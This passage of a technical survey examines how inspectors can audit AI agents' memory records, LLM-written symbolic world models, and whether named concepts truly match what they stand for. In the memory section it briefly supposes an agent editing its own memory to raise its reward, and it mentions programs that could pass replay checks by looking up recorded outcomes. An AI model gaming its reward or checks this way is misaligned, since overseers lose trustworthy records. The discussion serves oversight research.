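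| Whether the item is an observation, a user's statement, a tool's output or the agent's own conclusion | A guess that the agent has repeated until it looks like a fact |
| The original evidence and the operation that transformed it | A detail lost or altered in a summary |
| Every version, with its date | A correct entry replaced by a wrong update |
| The cue, the similarity scores, all the weights and the encoder version | A blend that looks like one episode, or a relevant item that the search missed |
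| Whether later evidence has contradicted or replaced the item | An outdated record that the search still returns |
| The actions, claims and new memories that used the item | Other conclusions that need checking once the item proves false |

Existing systems fall well short of this. Every memory system in the survey at least partly supports recording writes and retrievals, but none fully handles conflicts between memories or checks memories against evidence. Wang and colleagues assigned these ratings without an independent second coder, and they do not claim that their selection of systems is complete.

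The record of an entry's source also has to come from software outside the model. If the agent labels its own entries, it may mistakenly mark a guess as an observation, and the label would then make the guess more credible. Outside software can reliably log where a message came from, though it cannot tell whether the message is true. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that labels help only when they match the truth.

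DeChant argues that agents should never be able to edit their existing memories. An agent whose reward depends on reports from its own memory might learn to change the memory instead of its behaviour. A store that never deletes anything follows this rule and preserves the evidence an inspector needs, but it also keeps every false record available for recall. Marking a false record as invalid without deleting it solves this problem, provided that the search excludes marked records. Users would still need to be able to delete records for privacy, and a deletion can remove the evidence behind a past decision.

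An outside auditor also has to trust that nobody has altered the record since it was made. The descriptions of tracing systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed contain no mention of signatures or other protection that would reveal tampering. Without such protection, the auditor would have to take the operator's word that the memories on file are the ones the agent used.

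## What does a symbolic world model let an inspector check?

A symbolic world model holds rules for predicting what would happen next. An inspector can run these rules on any situation, including ones the agent has never met, which makes them easier to test in one respect than a memory's records of past events. Experts used to write such rules by hand, but in many recent systems a large language model writes them as program code, based on a record of what happened when the agent acted.

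### How a language model writes the rules

Much of this work builds on WorldCoder, a 2024 agent by Tang, Key and Ellis. It has a language model write one Python program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent then tests the program on recorded transitions (a state, an action and the state that followed) and sends wrong predictions back to the language model, which revises the code.

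Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, extend the method to ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Their agent repeats five steps:

1. It acts and stores the transition, including any reward.
2. A program turns each screen into a list of objects with properties such as position and colour.
3. The current world model predicts the outcome of every stored action, and a checker compares the predictions with what happened.
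4. If any prediction is wrong, the language model (Claude Opus 4.8) receives the mismatches and rewrites the program until it reproduces the whole record.
5. A planner then searches the program for actions that should earn a reward, or the agent tries out interactions it has rarely tested.

If a prediction fails during play, the agent drops the rest of its plan and adds the failure to the record. The mismatch also helps locate the fault. If only the player's horizontal position is wrong, both a human inspector and the language model can start by checking the rule for horizontal position.

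A program could pass the check by looking up the recorded outcomes, so OPINE-World rejects any program that refers to the file containing them. On some rounds, a separate critic also reviews code that has passed, looking for problems such as constants that fit only one level's layout.

The code alone doesn't explain why the language model adopted a rule, so OPINE-World also keeps plain-language notes on rejected explanations, the observations that ruled them out and open questions. The notes also help the agent. In five runs on one game, it needed 217 actions on average to clear the first three levels, compared with 438 when Courtis and colleagues removed the notes.

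### PoE-World and its hundreds of small rules

A single program that covers everything becomes hard to learn as the world gets more complicated. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead learn hundreds of small programs, each containing one causal rule. They tested the system on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls to reach a key.

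The system starts from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. A language model (GPT-4o) proposes reasons in words for each change it finds there, then turns each reason into a short Python program. One of the rules for Montezuma's Revenge covers jumping. Simplified, it reads:

```
if the action is FIRE:
    for each player whose feet touch a platform:
        set vertical velocity to -6
```

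A negative velocity means upward movement. The rule gives a single value, −6, but the world model needs probabilities because its rules are approximate and some events are random. The system therefore turns the value into a distribution that puts most of the probability on −6 and a little on every alternative. If the rule's condition isn't met, the distribution gives all values equal probability.

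Piriyakulkij and colleagues call each small program an expert and combine them as a weighted product of experts:

P(v) ∝ p₁(v)^θ₁ × p₂(v)^θ₂ × ... × pₙ(v)^θₙ

Here v is a possible value of an attribute, such as the player's vertical velocity, pᵢ(v) is the probability that rule i assigns to it, and θᵢ is the rule's weight. The ∝ means the system rescales the results to add up to 1. Training picks the weights that make the recorded observations most probable, with a penalty on large weights. It then deletes every rule whose weight is below 0.01.

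An invented example shows what the weights do. Suppose the velocity can only be −6, 0 or 2, and each rule gives 0.9 to the value it predicts and 0.05 to each of the other two. Some rules predict a jump (−6) and others predict that the player stays level (0).

| Rules that predict a jump | Rules that predict no movement | Chance of a jump | Chance of no movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, weight 1 | One, weight 1 | 49% | 49% |
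| One, weight 2 | One, weight 0.5 | 98% | 1% |
| One, weight 2 | Five, weight 0.5 each | 19% | 81% |

In the last row, someone who read only the rule with the largest weight would wrongly expect a jump, because the five weaker rules together outweigh it. A rule with a low weight may also describe something important that a near-copy covers too. For example, two identical rules with weights of 0.3 and 1.7 have exactly the same effect as one rule with a weight of 2. Lipton's warning about the weights in linear models applies to these weights too.

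The world model for Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of code. The examples in the paper run to about a dozen lines each, which suggests around 300 programs. A reader needs far fewer to explain one prediction, because only the programs that concern the attribute in question and whose conditions hold at that moment affect it. The others give a flat distribution, which multiplies every value's probability by the same amount and so cancels out when the system rescales the results. Software could list the programs that matter, with their weights.

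WorldCoder's program for the same game was shorter, at fewer than 100 lines, and would be easier to read, but it was much less accurate. It let the player fly around the map and included an ability to fire bullets that the game does not have.

The table shows average scores for both games, including altered versions with more objects in new arrangements. PPO is a standard method for training a neural network using rewards.

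| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with the same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing actions directly | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so PoE-World lost by about 12 points, though it did better than the other methods that had little data. PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the agent collected the key, which never happens in the demonstration. The planner is partly random and reached the key in 5 of 9 attempts, or 4 of 9 in the altered version. For the scores in the table, the planner was allowed three attempts with each world model.

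PoE-World's rules were good enough to plan with but often wrong in detail. On 1,000 random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, they predicted the complete next observation correctly 31% of the time and individual attributes of moving objects 76% of the time. The system also learned four short rules that act as hard constraints, one of which requires the player's feet to line up with the top of a platform. Removing these constraints barely changed prediction accuracy but cut the planner's successes from 5 to 2 out of 9, so an inspector who checked only accuracy would have missed how much the plans depended on them.

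### OneLife and worlds with chance events

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder problem. Its system, OneLife, learns the rules of Crafter, a survival game with zombies, skeletons and a long sequence of tools to make. It learns from a single episode, without rewards or goals, and many of the game's events depend on chance. A language model explores the game, and its episodes last about 400 steps on average, compared with about 100 for random play.

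Each rule, or law, has a precondition, which determines whether the law applies in the current situation, and an effect, which gives a distribution over the few attributes the law changes. The calculation is again a weighted product, and it includes only laws whose preconditions hold. A reader can therefore tell from a law's precondition when the law is used.

Chance makes the individual laws harder to interpret. One law moves every nearby zombie straight towards the player at each step, although zombies in the game move partly at random. Another predicts that skeletons never move, and a third predicts that they may shift by one square. Both skeleton laws always apply, and learned weights determine how much each counts. Someone who read either law alone would get a false idea of the game, even though the two combined may give reasonable probabilities.

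To test the model, Khan and colleagues wrote scenarios that each exercise one part of the game, such as collecting stone or fighting a zombie. The model had to rank the true next state against several impossible ones, like one where the player has moved without taking a step. They compared OneLife with PoE-World's way of fitting weights, using the same exploration method and law-writing process for both. OneLife ranked the true state higher on average than PoE-World's method did in 16 of 23 scenarios.

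OneLife's accuracy was still low. It ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for PoE-World's method, 13.0% for OneLife without learned weights and 8.5% for random guessing. WorldCoder, which assumes that nothing happens by chance, never ranked it first. So about four times out of five, a model written entirely in readable code rated some impossible outcome above the real one. An inspector can read such a model to learn what the agent expects, but should be cautious about treating it as a description of the world.

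### What an inspector can do with the code

The simplest check is to read a rule. OneLife's law for making a stone pickaxe requires the player to have at least one piece of wood and one of stone. The law then removes one of each and adds a pickaxe to the inventory. Anyone who knows a little Python can understand the law and compare it with the game.

An inspector can also run a what-if query by choosing a state and some actions and having the model predict the result, with no risk to anything real. Khan and colleagues used such queries to compare pairs of plans. In one pair, the player either tries to mine stone immediately or first collects wood and makes a pickaxe. The model predicted no stone for the first plan and three pieces for the second, and both predictions matched what happened in the game.

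In another pair, the player either attacks two zombies immediately or makes a sword first. The model correctly ranked the sword plan higher, but it rated the two plans at 1.67 and 2.03 points of damage per second, when the true figures were 1.0 and 2.0. It also ranked the third pair correctly. Three pairs are a small sample, and the zombie fight shows that a model can rank two plans correctly while badly underestimating the difference between them.

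A missing rule or condition is harder to notice than a wrong one because there is no incorrect line to find. Making tools in Crafter requires a nearby crafting table, but the stone pickaxe law never checks for one. A reader who knows the game could spot this and confirm it with a what-if query. If the player is in an empty field with one piece of wood and one of stone, the law still predicts a pickaxe.

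OPINE-World can find conditions missing from its model without knowing the game. It counts the outcomes of each action for each type of object. Suppose the player has pressed "right" ten times in situations the model treats as the same, and moved six times but stayed put four times. If nothing in the game is random, the model must be missing a condition that separates the moves from the failures. The system scores how mixed the outcomes are from 0 to 1, and these ten score 0.98. Splitting them by whether there was a wall to the right makes the outcomes in each group identical. With so few observations, the score falls only to 0.59, but it would approach 0 with more. In a game like Crafter, mixed outcomes may be due to chance, so the same test would raise false alarms.

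Finally, an inspector can edit a rule and predict the effect. One of OneLife's laws restores health one point at a time, up to a maximum of 20. If an inspector lowers the maximum to 9, the law should no longer apply to a player with 9 points. Running the model before and after the edit tests whether the inspector has understood it correctly. If the model still predicts a gain in health, another law must be producing it, which the inspector could not have learned from reading the first law alone.

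How far an edit spreads depends on how the code is organised. Courtis and colleagues changed the direction in which sliding doors move in one game and had the language model repair programs with different structures. The programs from the full version of OPINE-World needed changes to about 5 lines on average, while programs confined to one large transition function needed changes to about 314, nearly half their code. When the researchers changed the game's timer instead, the averages were about 100 lines for the full version and 164 for the single-function programs. A person might make smaller repairs than the language model did. Still, an inspector can predict the effect of changing five lines in one function much more easily than the effect of rewriting half a program.

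### Two programs that fit the same record

Replay verification checks a program against the agent's recorded transitions. It guarantees that the program reproduces those transitions in the properties that the checker compares, but not that the program is right about anything else.

OPINE-World's notes contain a real case. One game has a gate that moves when something presses a plate. On two early levels, the agent had never pressed the plate twice without resetting the gate in between. Two rules fitted everything it had seen. Under the first, a press opens the gate and it stays open. Under the second, each press switches the gate between open and closed. In simplified form:

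| Event | In the early record? | Rule 1: stays open | Rule 2: switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the plate | Yes | Open | Open |
| Reset the gate | Yes | Closed | Closed |
| Press the plate | Yes | Open | Open |
| Press the plate again | No | Open | Closed |

The agent adopted the first rule, which passed replay. On a later level it pressed the plate twice in a row, and the gate closed. A robot that relied on the first rule could have planned a route through a closed gate, and anyone who read the rule would have found it sensible.

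Records leave out a great deal even in small worlds. A game with ten switches has 1,024 combinations of settings, so a record of several hundred actions can't cover them all. To measure the effect, Courtis and colleagues gave OPINE-World a fixed record of 757 actions from one game, then tested its programs on 100,000 transitions from random play. Over five runs, the programs predicted 83.9% of the transitions exactly. Programs confined to one large transition function predicted 73.2%, and programs with a separate set of rules for each type of object predicted 64.4%. A planner may do worse than these figures suggest because it searches for unusual states that lead to a reward, which random play seldom reaches.

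In physical tasks, a program can also have the wrong form and still fit each step closely. For example, it might predict that a pushed block keeps sliding when the block actually stops as soon as the pushing does. The error over one step is small, but it grows as the planner predicts further ahead. To address this, *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) first runs short experiments to choose between a few possible forms, then sets the numbers in the chosen program by minimising its error over many steps instead of one.

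Planning with the resulting programs succeeded 69.0% of the time across four simulated control tasks, 23.5 percentage points more than the best earlier code-based method. Success at reaching a target with an arm rose from 8% to 72%. Success at pushing an object was only 22%, and rechecking the most promising plans in the true physics simulator closed most of the gap, so the readable program was still a poor substitute for the real dynamics in that task.

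An inspector can use the same idea without building a new system. After checking that a program fits the record, the inspector can write a rival program that fits it equally well and look for an action for which the two predict different results. In the gate example, that action is a second press. This works only if the inspector thinks of the rival, and OPINE-World's list of open questions and rarely tested interactions would be a good place to start looking for one.

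Checking a plan against the rules has the same limit as checking the rules against a record. In SCOPE, the household agent described earlier, a validator can approve a plan that then fails in the simulated home because the symbolic world lacks a predicate. Zhan and colleagues have the agent note which predicates are often missing and which actions tend to expose them. An inspector could use these notes to identify where the validator's approval is less reliable.

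### Where the symbols come from

A rule about players and platforms can be applied only after the players and platforms have been identified. PoE-World gets its objects from OCAtari, a tool that works out their positions from the game's internal memory. OCAtari did not detect objects reliably, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues corrected it by hand for each game, which is one reason they tested only two. OneLife receives a complete and exact description of the state from a version of Crafter that Khan and colleagues rebuilt for the purpose. Neither result shows that the same rules could be learned from camera images.

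Bai and Xiong compare three sources of symbols for the simulated control tasks: the simulator's own state, conventional computer-vision tools and a vision-language model. The vision-language model could recognise objects but did not give reliable coordinates, which a planner needs to move an arm to the right place.

Replay verification also depends on where the symbols come from. If a detector never reports an object, that object is missing from both the predictions and the recorded outcomes, so the program can still pass. OPINE-World reduces this risk when it learns from the screen, because the checker compares the predicted colour of each cell with its actual colour. The language model also writes the code that extracts the objects, so an inspector can read that step. Writing such code is practical because the games consist of small grids of coloured cells. With photographs or video, a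 neural network would normally extract the objects, and an inspector would also have to check whether its symbols mean what their names suggest.

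## How can anyone tell what the symbols stand for?

A rule such as "stop if there is a red light" helps an inspector only if the variable `red_light` is true when there is a red light and false when there isn't. Nothing in the program enforces this. In an agent that works from camera images, a trained encoder usually sets the variable, and someone chose its name before training began, so whether the variable matches its name has to be checked separately. Some researchers argue that an inspector's ability to understand the agent depends entirely on that match.

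### The argument that names do no work

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, disputes the common view that logical and probabilistic models are easier to interpret than neural networks. Wentworth's example is a small causal model of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, rain or the sprinkler can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The argument has three premises:

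1. The model's behaviour does not depend on its labels. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the names, every calculation would come out the same.
2. Interpreting a model means linking its internal variables to things in the world. For example, researchers have interpreted a neuron when they find that it responds reliably to trees.
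3. This link is as hard to check for a node named "tree" as for an unnamed neuron. In both cases, someone has to ignore the name and work out what the variable responds to.

Wentworth concludes that a node named "rain" poses the same problem as an unnamed neuron. Wentworth also suggests it may even be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because nobody assumes they already understand an unlabelled node.

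Drew McDermott gave programmers a similar warning decades earlier, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). McDermott argued that a programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be proved, and advised calling the loop G0034 to see whether anyone still believed that it understood something. *Truly Part of You* retells another of McDermott's examples, a program that records that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program runs exactly as before but no longer seems to contain much knowledge about happiness. A 2023 note titled *wishful mnemonics* recounts that Melanie Mitchell later listed such "wishful mnemonics" among the fallacies in how people think about AI.

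The warning applies even more strongly to world models written by language models. In OPINE-World, the language model chooses both the rules and the variable names, and language models are very good at choosing plausible names.

### Replies to the argument

Labels don't affect the behaviour of a classical planner, which would find the same plan if every predicate had a random name. They can affect behaviour when a language model reads them. GPT-4o writes the plans in SCOPE, the household agent, so renaming its predicates could well change what it does. The names would then influence behaviour whether or not they were accurate, so their influence doesn't help an inspector much.

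Most of the replies posted under Wentworth's essay accept this premise and object to other parts of the argument. One review compares how many unlabelled parameters a probabilistic program and a neural network need to solve the same problem, calling these numbers M and N. The program is plainly easier to interpret if M is 5 and N is 5,000, but nobody can interpret either if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion. The review does not dispute any of the three premises for a single variable, but it rejects the conclusion because checking five links is far less work than checking 5,000. How much this helps depends on whether M stays small in complex domains, which the reviewer doubts.

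Another commenter argues that interpretation involves more than linking variables to the world. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on a large probabilistic model, that would be a major advance even if they couldn't yet say what most of the model's nodes stood for. Someone who builds the probabilistic model directly has this knowledge from the start. Similarly, an inspector of a hybrid agent already knows how its planner compares actions.

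Hand-designed vocabularies are relevant to the premise that checking a named node is as hard as checking a neuron. A commenter who works on probabilistic programming says that people usually design the set of programs such a system can learn, so its building blocks already have a meaning. Another replies that the important word in "deep learning" is "learning", since a neural network would also be readable if someone chose the meaning of each neuron and set its weights by hand. This reply is convincing for the parts that people design, but it doesn't cover variables set by a trained encoder, which include most of a hybrid agent's information about its surroundings.

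A mistake is easier to find in a named variable than in an unnamed neuron, because the inspector knows from the name what to test. Anyone can show the encoder a picture of a pedestrian and see whether `pedestrian` becomes true. With an unnamed neuron, the inspector first has to guess what it might represent. Named objects allowed researchers to notice that a Pong agent was following the wrong one. But names help only people who run the test, and they make mistakes harder to notice for people who just read the trace.

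### Reasoning shortcuts

Wrong names matter because training often fails to give each variable its intended meaning. Research on neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural encoder with logical rules, has found that this happens even when the rules are correct and the data contain no errors. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction to the subject, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this problem a reasoning shortcut. The system gives accurate answers that obey its rules, but it reaches them using wrongly grounded concepts ("concepts" is this literature's term for the named variables).

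Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. An encoder sets a variable for each from a dashcam image, and the rule turns the variables into an action. The training data usually contain only the correct action, because having people label the concepts in every image is expensive. Suppose the encoder learns to swap the two variables. The last column of the table shows what happens if engineers put the same encoder into an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

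| In the scene | Encoder reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stops, correctly | Stops, but should go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, but should stop |
| Both | Both | Stops, correctly | Stops, correctly |

The car does the right thing in every scene, but when it stops for a pedestrian, the trace lists a red light as the reason. Like the corridor robot's "wet" label, the trace is faithful but misleading, and a counterfactual test on `red_light` would not expose the error. Formal verification has the same weakness. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but since that symbol actually stands for a red light, the proof would only show that the car stops for red lights.

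Marconato and colleagues explain how to count the shortcuts in a task. The encoder can confuse any combinations of concepts that lead to the same action. If M combinations lead to one action, there are Mᴹ ways to map them onto one another. Here three combinations lead to stopping and one to going, so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 mappings always produce the correct action. One is the intended mapping and the other 26 are shortcuts. The count assumes the encoder is flexible enough to learn any of them, though it may still learn the intended one. Researchers have found shortcuts in many standard test tasks, but nobody knows how often they occur in deployed systems.

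### When training data rule shortcuts out

More dashcam images labelled with the same rule would not correct the swap, even if they covered every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the swapped encoder still leads to the right label for each image. Training data rule out shortcuts only when a single mapping fits both the data and the rules.

A few examples can be enough to fix what the symbols stand for. Suppose a system sees pairs of handwritten digits and is told only their sums. From "4 and 5 make 9" and "3 and 2 make 5", it could wrongly learn to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding "5 and 5 make 10" fixes the reading of 5, and adding "5 and 3 make 8" then fixes 3. With those known, the original examples fix 4 and 2. This works only if the encoder reads each digit separately, because an encoder that takes in both at once could swap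 their order without changing the sum.

For the car, adding a second rule helps more than adding images. If the training data include the correct action both in normal driving and in an emergency, a red light alone no longer has the same labels as a pedestrian alone. Only "pedestrian" and "both" still share the same two actions, which leaves 2² = 4 mappings and reduces the number of shortcuts from 26 to 3. In those three, the encoder always detects pedestrians correctly and can be wrong only about whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present.

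If the count falls to zero, any encoder that fits the labels perfectly, given unlimited data, gets every concept right in situations like those it was trained on. Marconato and colleagues review a proof of this, which assumes that the image determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the label. It also assumes that when a system splits its confidence between concepts with different labels, its confidence in its answer falls. This last assumption holds for the probabilistic systems they discuss.

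Labelling the concepts themselves is the most direct remedy, but a flexible encoder can fit the labelled combinations and still misread others, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination. Anchoring each concept to a few labelled examples, called prototypes, requires fewer labels. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), such methods provably reduce shortcuts if the concepts are reasonably easy to separate, but earlier versions needed a new hand-made training objective for each task. Researchers had tried four of the remedies that Marconato and colleagues compare, including concept labels and prototypes, on a dataset of real driving images, and none removed every shortcut.

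An agent that learns its rules as well as its concepts can go wrong in more ways. Suppose it must learn whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data never include an even digit followed by an odd one. The agent could represent even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then learn to subtract the second from the first. It would be correct on every pair in training, getting 0 when both digits are even or both are odd, and 1 when an odd digit comes before an even one. On the missing kind of pair, it would get −1 instead of 1. A check of the concepts alone would not find this error, because the mistake is in the rule.

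For an agent like OPINE-World, which learns both, checking predictions against the colours on the screen gives some protection. Marconato and colleagues discuss a similar remedy, which requires the system to reconstruct the input from its concepts. This prevents the encoder from merging two things that look different, but not from swapping their labels. A program that consistently swapped the labels "wall" and "floor" could still reproduce the screen perfectly.

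### Concept leakage

A variable can match its name most of the time and still carry information about something else, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the corridor robot's encoder estimated the chance of a wet floor directly from the image, and its designers trained it to predict travel times. Crowds also slow the robot down, but the robot has no variable for them. If a dry, crowded corridor takes 30 seconds, the encoder can get the time right by reporting an 83% chance that the floor is wet, because 10 + 0.83 × 24 is about 30. If crowds are rare, `wet` would look accurate in most tests, but on a crowded day a person reading the trace would wrongly conclude that the floor was probably wet.

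Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models. In these models, one network, g, turns an input x into named concepts, and a second part, f, turns the concepts into an answer, f(g(x)) (*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, 2025). *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of leakage in which a model gets better at predicting "male" by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

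Leakage can occur even if the designers train g first and f afterwards. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment that found leakage in a model trained in this order to tell odd digits from even ones. If the designers instead train f on the true values of the concepts, f never receives the extra information and cannot learn to use it.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two measures of leakage for four designs. Concept-task leakage is the extra information a predicted concept carries about the answer, beyond what the concept's true value carries. Inter-concept leakage is the extra information two predicted concepts carry about each other. Both are zero if the predictions contain nothing beyond the concepts themselves.

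| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding (a vector for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The two designs with richer concepts leaked about twice as much information about the answer as the standard one, though the figures come from a single training run of each. The energy-based design has the best leakage scores because it predicts the answer from the image rather than its concepts, so the concepts pass on no extra information. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the answer depends on the concepts.

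Designers sometimes have a reason to tolerate leakage, because a list of named concepts rarely contains everything that matters. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some models perform substantially worse when the final step can use only the named concepts. For the corridor robot, it would be better to add a variable for crowds, but someone would first have to notice that crowds matter.

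### Concept-Grounded World Models

The stop rule allows shortcuts because it treats red lights and pedestrians alike. Rules that give each concept a different role allow fewer shortcuts. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules to train an encoder without labelling any concepts in the images.

Their system, the Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM), learns grid games from pictures. In the harder game, Two Rooms, the agent has to step on a button to open a door, avoid lava and reach a goal in the other room. For each cell of the grid, the encoder gives a number from 0 to 1 for each of six concepts: agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door. The designers supply rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "next" to ordinary logic. The rules are of three kinds:

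- Specifications are true of some recorded games and false of others, such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal". Each game comes with a yes-or-no label for each specification, and these are the only labels.
- Constraints hold in every game. For example, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, and the next cell is not the door, then the next cell is a wall.
- Transition rules give the next state for each state and action. They serve as the world model, so the system has no dynamics to learn.

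Training adjusts the encoder until its outputs satisfy the constraints, fit the labels and agree with the states that the transition rules predict. Nobody specifies what the button looks like, but under one constraint, if the door is still closed at the next step and open at the one after, the agent has just moved onto the button. The encoder therefore has to detect something in the picture that fits this constraint. Training would have produced the same result if the designers had called the button G0034 in every rule. The variable gets its meaning from the rules, which partly answers Wentworth and McDermott, since the name is now shorthand for a set of conditions that people can read.

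The encoder can also satisfy a rule by getting its condition wrong. CGWM turns each rule into arithmetic so that training can improve the encoder gradually. If the condition of an "if ... then" rule has truth a and its conclusion has truth b, the rule has truth 1 − a + ab. Suppose the encoder assigns 0.9 to the condition that the agent tried to move right and stayed put, and 0.2 to the conclusion that a wall is there. The rule's truth is then only 0.28. Raising the wall's value to 0.9 increases the rule's truth to 0.91, but lowering the condition's value to 0.1 increases it to 0.92, so the encoder could satisfy the rule just as well by failing to detect the agent. Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by letting such rules adjust only the conclusion's value.

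They compared CGWM with two other systems. NeSy-MM, an earlier neuro-symbolic model, received the same rules and labels as CGWM. LeWM is a neural world model with no named concepts, so they used the true concepts from 300 games to train a linear probe that reads the concepts from its internal state. The table gives F1 scores on Two Rooms after training on 3,200 games. F1 accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

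| System | All concepts, read from an image | All concepts, 40 predicted steps later | Agent and door only, 40 predicted steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGWM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NeSy-MM | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| LeWM with a probe | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

With only 50 training games, CGWM still scored 0.98 both on images and after 40 steps, while LeWM's score after 40 steps fell to 0.86. CGWM stays accurate because it applies the true rules of the game, whereas LeWM has to learn the rules and its errors build up.

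On single images, however, the probe read the concepts from LeWM as accurately as CGWM reported them. This supports Wentworth's view that a network without named concepts can be just as interpretable once someone has linked its internal state to the world. People have to provide images with labelled concepts for the probe, and rules for CGWM.

CGWM needs a lot of rules. For Two Rooms, Andreoni and colleagues wrote 3 specifications, 16 constraints and 3 transition rules, most of which apply to every cell. The rules must describe the game completely, the game must have no randomness, and every concept must be visible in a single image. The encoder also processes each cell separately, which rules out many shortcuts before training begins.

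Even complete knowledge was not enough. NeSy-MM had the same knowledge but misread many concepts. CGWM's score on images fell to 0.25 when the rules' conditions could also be adjusted, and to 0.18 when it calculated truth with minimums and maximums instead of products. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that weaker knowledge may bring reasoning shortcuts back. The method therefore suits tasks where people know exactly how the world works but lack labelled images, which is seldom the case for a robot in a building or a car on a road.

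### Tests that can establish grounding

Before training, a designer can check whether the rules and data allow shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues describe a program, countrss, that estimates how many shortcuts a task has, and a newer method that determines whether there are any. Both examine only the task, so they can't show which mapping a particular encoder has learned.

An inspector can check what each variable stands for by comparing it with labels that people have supplied, but the result depends heavily on which images are used. Suppose that of 1,000 dashcam images, 900 show neither a red light nor a pedestrian, 50 show both, 40 show only a red light and 10 show only a pedestrian. A variable called `pedestrian` that actually detects red lights would be right in 950 of them, or 95%. It would be wrong in all 10 images that show only a pedestrian, so the test needs many more of those.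 A table of true concepts against predicted ones shows whether the encoder has swapped two concepts or merged them. The inspector can fix a swap by exchanging the two names, but renaming can't separate merged concepts.

When two things nearly always occur together, the inspector may have to change the input to tell which one a symbol stands for. Editing the pedestrian out of an image while leaving the traffic light alone should change only `pedestrian`. For the corridor robot, the inspector could shine a lamp on a dry floor to see whether `wet` responds to glare. Changing `wet` by hand would not show this.

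Changing variables by hand can expose leakage, though. If an inspector replaces the predicted concepts with their true values, the answers should improve or stay the same. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that a model with leakage may get worse, because the correction erases the extra information it was using. It measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 90%, the other 10 points come from leakage or from a route around the concepts.

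*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the answer. The inspector trains one simple classifier to predict the answer from the true values of these concepts, and another to predict it from their predicted values. If the second does better, the predicted values contain information about the answer that the concepts themselves don't.

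A shifted environment tests whether the concepts still work when the task changes, as the ambulance example does. Andreoni and colleagues changed the door in Two Rooms so that it opened and closed at every step once the agent had pressed the button. They gave CGWM the new transition rules and left its encoder alone. CGWM solved 94.9% of these games, compared with 96.3% of the original ones. In another version, with three times as much lava, it solved 88.4%. LeWM solved only 7.2% of the games with the new door, but it had no way to receive the new rules, so its failure is little evidence of whether its concepts were wrong. CGWM's success is better evidence about its concepts, because it planned each game from the first image and a misplaced door or button would have ruined most plans. But a shifted environment tests only the concepts that the new task depends on.

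When nobody has labelled the concepts, an inspector can train several encoders and compare them. If two encoders produce equally accurate answers but disagree about which images contain a pedestrian, at least one of them is wrong. Marconato and colleagues describe bears, a method that trains 5 to 10 encoders to differ from one another and averages their outputs, so the system reports low confidence in the concepts they disagree about. Agreement is only weak evidence that the encoders are right, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

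## Does the decision really pass through the parts that can be read?

Readable memories and correctly named symbols explain a choice only if the choice depends on them. An agent can have an accurate world model and still act for reasons that are not in it. How easily this happens depends mainly on the decision engine. Some engines compare options using only the world model, while others leave much of the comparison to a neural network.

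### Planning that compares every option

The corridor robot works out a time for each corridor and takes the faster one. A planner that compares every possible plan in this way leaves a complete record of how it got from the symbols to its choice. The choice follows from the world model and the goal, so someone else could run a different planner on the same model and goal and get the same answer, unless there is a tie for the best plan.

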